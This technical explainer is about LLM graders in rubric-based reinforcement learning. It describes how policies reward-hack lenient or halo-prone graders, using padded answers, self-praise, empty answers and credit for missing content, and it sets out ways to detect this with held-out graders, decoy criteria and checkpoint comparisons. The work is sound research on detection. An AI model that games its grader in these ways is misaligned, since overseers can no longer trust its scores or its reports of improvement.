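Models also allow remedies that are impossible with people. A builder can clear a grader's context between scores, change one word of a response or prompt and have the response graded again, or retrain an open-weight grader until a specific error becomes less common.

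Only some models repeat their verdicts exactly. The Decider gave identical verdicts when researchers repeated their requests minutes later. GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't let users turn off random sampling, gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items. Hosted models can also change between runs. Sunkavalli checked for this by having every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, with random sampling turned off.

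Human raters may remember a workshop for months, whereas examples in a prompt affect only the calls that include them. The effects of fine-tuning last until someone replaces the weights, including the effects of any mistakes in the training scores.

| Remedy for people | Version for an AI grader | Human evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error training | Warning in the prompt | Reduced halo and leniency but not inaccuracy, and sometimes made ratings less accurate | Large gains against fake citations, but strict warnings turned real differences into ties | Carries over poorly. Remove the misleading feature where possible. |
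| Frame-of-reference training | Scored examples in the prompt | Improved accuracy in two meta-analyses, with practice and feedback probably important | Gain of 2.7 points on chemistry answers, mixed results on chatbot conversations | Worth trying, with uneven examples and a separate check for offset |
| Extended practice on expert scores | Fine-tuning | Repeated practice improved accuracy, especially with feedback | Much better than prompting on chemistry answers, uneven for a general-purpose model | Promising for a stable task with many expert scores |
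| Observation training and diaries | Quoting evidence before scoring | Diaries improved agreement, but a study of supervisors found no benefit | Step-by-step analysis clearly helped one of five graders | Useful for audits, uncertain for accuracy |
| Averaging several raters | Panel of different models | Improved accuracy | Graders repeated most of one another's confident errors, and panels rarely beat the best grader | Carries over only if the graders' errors differ |
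| Averaging one rater's repeated scores | Repeated calls to one model | Hard to test because people remember their first score | More consistent scores, with little or no gain in accuracy | Use to reduce random variation, not bias |

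## Checking whether a training run exploited the grader

Training gives a policy thousands of chances to find a grader's mistakes. If the grader passes polished answers that never explain how to keep insulin cool, the policy can get a higher reward by writing polished answers. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. The reward curve can't reveal it, because the curve shows only the grader's scores, which the policy has learned to raise.

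A builder can check for reward hacking in five steps:

1. Before training, set aside a stronger grader from another model family and never use it for rewards.
2. Every 20 to 25 training steps, have the policy answer the same few hundred held-out prompts, and score the answers with both graders.
3. Track the criteria that only the training grader credits.
4. Have at least two graders compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric.
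5. Read early and late answers side by side, starting with those on which the graders disagree most.

These steps can show that a policy exploited its grader. Finding out whether halo or an order effect was responsible takes further tests.

### Scoring checkpoints with two graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored answers from each checkpoint with the same rubrics and grading prompt, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's came from the graders, not the rubrics.

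When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, its scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader scored 31.6% at that step.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper divergence between the training grader's scores and those of a separate grader. The training grader was also GPT-4o-mini, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to prompts from other benchmarks. In the largest medical run, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

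The size of the gap at one checkpoint is weak evidence of exploitation, because the training grader may just be lenient. Yang and colleagues look for scores that move in opposite directions across checkpoints, which constant leniency can't cause.

A held-out grader can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case in which the policy's answers fooled the held-out grader too. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched human experts only modestly better than GPT-4o-mini did. On medical criteria, the panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 80.5, compared with 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Macro-F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Experts should therefore grade some of the answers from late in training themselves.

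This design can also hide halo. The training grader and the panel both scored all criteria in one call, so an impression they shared would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate calls on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. But those answers came from GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against the grader, and similar agreement doesn't show whether the errors were less correlated. It is safer to have the held-out grader score each criterion in its own call.

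A builder who can't afford frequent panel scores can use the policy's own token probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculated:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric in view. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at .91 to .97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. It can help indicate when to stop training, but not which grading error the policy exploited.

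### Criteria that only the training grader credits

Average scores don't show where the graders part ways. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The increase in medicine was nearly the same for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

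The rate can rise even if the policy learns no new way to exploit the grader. Some verdicts change between checkpoints by chance, and once real gains run out, wrong credits make up more of the remaining changes. It also helps to track the share of *all* criteria that only the training grader credits. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training grader alone credited 41.5% of criteria at step 600, while Sonnet alone credited 2.5%.

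Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit. In 36.0% of cases the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, in 34.6% it had treated implied content as stated, and in 29.4% it had accepted a related point in place of the exact one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same for both graders.

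Halo could explain any of the three. A grader with a good overall impression of an answer may be more likely to treat unstated points as implied. GPT-5.4 was asked only to identify which requirement the grader had failed to enforce, so its explanations can't be used to distinguish halo from careless reading.

### Comparing answers without the rubric

Even if the held-out grader agrees that the policy now meets more criteria, the answers may be worse, because the rubric may leave out something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger training grader, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same panel models preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

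After training, the policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded content for being present, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted material. This is a gap in the rubric, so even a grader with no halo effect would have rewarded the same answers.

The comparison without a rubric was not neutral, though. Its prompt asked the graders to rate conciseness and factual correctness, among other qualities, before giving an overall score. It also told them to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which favoured the starting model's shorter answers.

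The choice of grader can reverse the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on a weighted sum, then had two grader models compare, without a rubric, its answers and those of the untrained model. The table shows how often each grader preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
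| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a builder would have reported a great success if DeepSeek had been the only grader, and a failure if Luna had been. When two graders disagree this much, people need to read the answers.

### Reading early and late answers

Some problems are obvious from reading the answers. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained medical policy in "Scoring Higher, Answering Worse" replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every answer from late in training ran to the length limit, and these answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

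Neither example is good evidence of halo. In the medical example, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the loss. In the other, a list of headings can satisfy a criterion about organisation without raising the grader's scores on the other criteria.

A reviewer who reads answers one at a time can miss a gradual change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that compares early and late answers in a training log, proposes a possible shortcut and then searches for the step at which it began. The agent found the hacking in all six runs of the paper's main test, while two simpler monitors that judged steps separately missed three runs each. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

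### Which errors a policy finds

Wang and colleagues knew when hacking began because they had planted the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

reward = rubric score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second grader detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts, for eight runs in total. The policy exploited the bonus in six runs. The exceptions were blessings on the instruction-following prompts and the fixed format on the health prompts, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features on those prompts.

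The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
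| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy was quicker to exploit features that already appeared in good answers. This pattern is tentative, since there were only six runs, but it raises a concern about halo. Exact temperatures are rewarded in their own right, so a policy would learn to give them anyway, and it would also receive any unearned credit they bring on other criteria.

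CHERRL did not test halo or order effects. Its bonus was the same size however good the rest of the answer was. That resembles the part of halo that comes from a feature outside the rubric, such as polish, but it can't show what happens when a high score on one criterion raises the scores on others. Training with the self-praise bonus still lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

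A policy can exploit an error only if it produces the responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share that contain the exploitable pattern, and FPR is how often the grader wrongly accepts it. The experiment used mathematics problems and 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket. The policy almost never wrote these on its own, so it was first fine-tuned to produce them at different rates.

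The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. The policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, where a false credit was often the only reward in its group and therefore produced a large advantage.

A builder can make the same estimate for halo before training. Suppose 5% of the 2,048 responses in each step give exact temperatures but no cooling advice, and the grader wrongly credits 30% of those for cooling. The exposure is 2,048 × 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 31 unearned credits per step. If the grader wrongly credits only 5% of responses that have poor temperatures and no cooling advice, halo probably accounts for most of the 31. Lyu and colleagues' graders gave one verdict per answer, so their results don't show how much exposure is dangerous when one criterion's credit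 is only part of a rubric score.

### Training on a changing set of criteria

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so no single criterion always contributes to the policy's reward. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses in a group.

For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping half of the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores changed much less, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the later decline.

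Most of these results come from single runs, and in the one setting that was repeated, the two runs lead to different conclusions about dropout. These were medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter policy with the same dropout rate, and they averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so dropout appeared to add three points in one run and nothing in the other.

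The experiment doesn't isolate halo either. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged them all in one call before the software dropped any. If a good impression raises all 30 verdicts, it also raises the 15 that remain after the drop. The gains therefore probably came from blocking shortcuts that worked on particular criteria.

Yang and colleagues made a measurement that would be useful in a search for halo. On a small set of science answers, dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variance in the reward, because the remaining verdicts were correlated with the dropped ones. In a rubric of eight equally weighted criteria, an average correlation of about .27 would produce this result. Halo could cause such a correlation, but so could duplicate criteria or qualities that really do occur together in answers.

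Dropping similarly worded criteria together as a block improved on random dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, which suggests that duplicates were part of the problem. But the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated random-dropout runs, and the better one scored higher than either block-dropout run.

### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) comes closest to testing for halo. It defines "vacuous credit" as a high score on a criterion whose required content is missing from the response. In one case, a rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived. The policy only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

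To measure how often a grader gives credit without the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses from training that the grader had credited. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one without the content that the criterion required and one without some generic statements irrelevant to the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the responses without the required content, compared with 93.1% of those without the generic statements. GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8% and 95.0%, respectively.

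Such errors can change what the policy learns. In the first insulin example, response B never explains how to keep insulin cool, and its advantage is zero. If the grader gave B credit for that explanation anyway, B's advantage would rise to 0.79.

Halo would produce vacuous credit, because the rest of the response still makes a good impression after the edit. A vague criterion or a generally lenient grader would produce it too, and Fan and Yoon's test doesn't separate these explanations. To separate them, the tester could delete the cooling advice, then make a second edit that also replaces the correct temperatures with wrong ones. If the cooling credit survives the first edit but not the second, the grader was giving it because of the correct temperatures, which is halo. If it survives both, the criterion is too vague or the grader too lenient.

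In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Removing these checks and a related cap on unsupported claims lowered results on two benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points, with one run per setting. But the grader gives all three scores in the same call, so a good impression of the response could raise all of them.

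### Diagnostics for halo and order effects

Three further measurements can narrow down the cause, and a builder can take all of them from saved checkpoints.

One check is whether the training grader's errors, measured against reference scores, become more correlated across criteria during the run. A rising correlation suggests that the policy has moved towards answers that trigger halo. Correlations between the raw scores are less useful because they also rise if the policy's answers become more evenly good across criteria, and they are hard to interpret once nearly every verdict is "met". The reference scores should come from the held-out grader, using a separate call for each criterion, and experts should check a sample, because halo in the reference scores would also make the errors correlate.

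Next, the builder grades the same answers jointly and separately at an early and a late checkpoint:

growth = (joint − separate) at the late checkpoint − (joint − separate) at the early one

Regrading one policy's checkpoints both jointly and separately is a more direct test of whether the policy exploited the grader than Zhang and colleagues' comparison of policies trained on joint and separate grades. If the gap between joint and separate scores grows during training, the policy's answers have come to benefit from joint grading, as they would if the policy had exploited halo between criteria. If joint scores are half a point higher at every checkpoint, joint grading is merely more lenient.

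The same calculation works for order effects if the training order replaces joint grading and the average over other orders replaces separate grading. If the training order's advantage grows, carry-over is a likely cause. A fixed position effect cancels within each group, so the policy can't exploit it.

The third measurement uses a decoy, a criterion that the answers have no reason to address. For the insulin prompt, it might be "The response explains how to dispose of used needles". The builder adds the decoy to the grading prompt in monitoring calls only, checks that the answers don't address it, and records how often the grader credits it. The rate should stay near zero. If the rate rises mainly among answers that do well on other criteria, halo is the likely cause. If it is equally high among good and poor answers, the grader is generally lenient.

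### Three runs with the same reward curve

Suppose three training runs use an insulin rubric with four equally weighted criteria: temperatures, cooling, packing and clarity. In each run, the training grader's average score rises from 5 out of 10 at step 0 to 6 at step 200 and 7 at step 400. All the scores below are invented.

In the first run, the answers really improve. In the second, they stay the same, but the provider updates the grader twice, and each update makes it a point more lenient. In the third, only the temperatures improve, and the grader pulls all the other scores halfway towards the temperature score. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that separate calls halve this pull.

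| Measurement at steps 0, 200 and 400 | Real improvement | Growing leniency | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader, average | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Training grader, temperatures | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6.6, 8.2 |
| Training grader, each other criterion | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5.8, 6.6 |
| Reference score, temperatures | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 6.6, 8.2 |
| Reference score, each other criterion | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
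| Joint minus separate, each other criterion | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Answers from step 0, graded again | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5 |

The reference scores measure the real improvement. Regrading the old answers shows whether the grader has become more lenient, because a frozen grader would give them the same scores each time. A frozen grader that was lenient from the start would score above the reference by the same amount at every checkpoint, so its leniency couldn't explain the rise in scores.

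The third run's averages could also mean that the policy learned a separate trick for each criterion, but individual answers can distinguish this from halo. Suppose two answers from step 400 both deserve 5 for cooling, but one scores 7.2 for temperature and the other 9.2. With halo, the grader gives them 6.1 and 7.1 for cooling, so the error grows with the temperature score. Separate tricks would not produce this link. Real data would be noisier, so the builder needs a few hundred answers to check whether the cooling error rises with the temperature score.

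### An experiment that would isolate halo

None of these studies varied halo while holding everything else constant. An experiment could do so by letting software create the halo.

The experimenter would choose five criteria that a program can score, such as the share of required facts an answer contains or how closely it keeps to a word limit. Some of the criteria should conflict with each other, because halo does the most harm when they do. The program's scores would be the true scores. Before calculating the reward, the software would pull them towards an artificial general impression g with strength λ, as in the earlier model of a grader with halo. All runs would use the same starting policy, prompts and training settings.

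| Condition | What the impression g depends on | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No impression (λ = 0) | All five criteria improve according to their weights |
| Halo from one criterion | The answer's score on the first criterion | The first criterion improves most, partly at the others' expense |
| Halo from outside the rubric | The answer's length | Answers grow longer without meeting more criteria |
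| Shuffled halo | The first-criterion score of an answer to a different prompt | Slower learning, with the same balance as the clean runs |

The shuffled condition adds errors of similar size that are unrelated to the answer being graded. If the policy does worse with real halo than with shuffled halo, the added noise can't be the reason. Halo based on the average of all five criteria would leave a weighted sum unchanged, so it is worth testing only with a gate.

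The experiment takes 35 training runs, with five random seeds for the clean condition and five for each of the three halo conditions at both λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.6. Lyu and colleagues' main experiment had 36 runs and used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Like them, the experimenter should record predictions before training. For halo from the first criterion, the experimenter can use the effective weights to predict how fast each criterion should improve early in training. The experimenter should also check that the starting policy produces enough uneven answers for halo to matter.

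A second stage would replace the artificial halo with a real grader. The experimenter would estimate the grader's halo by altering one quality of an answer at a time, then use the first stage's results to predict how the policy should change. The policy would then be trained on joint and separate grades while the program continues to measure the true scores. If the policy shifts much further than predicted, some other grading error is contributing. Testing for order effects would take two more runs with joint grading, one that keeps the criteria in a fixed order and one that draws a new order for each group.
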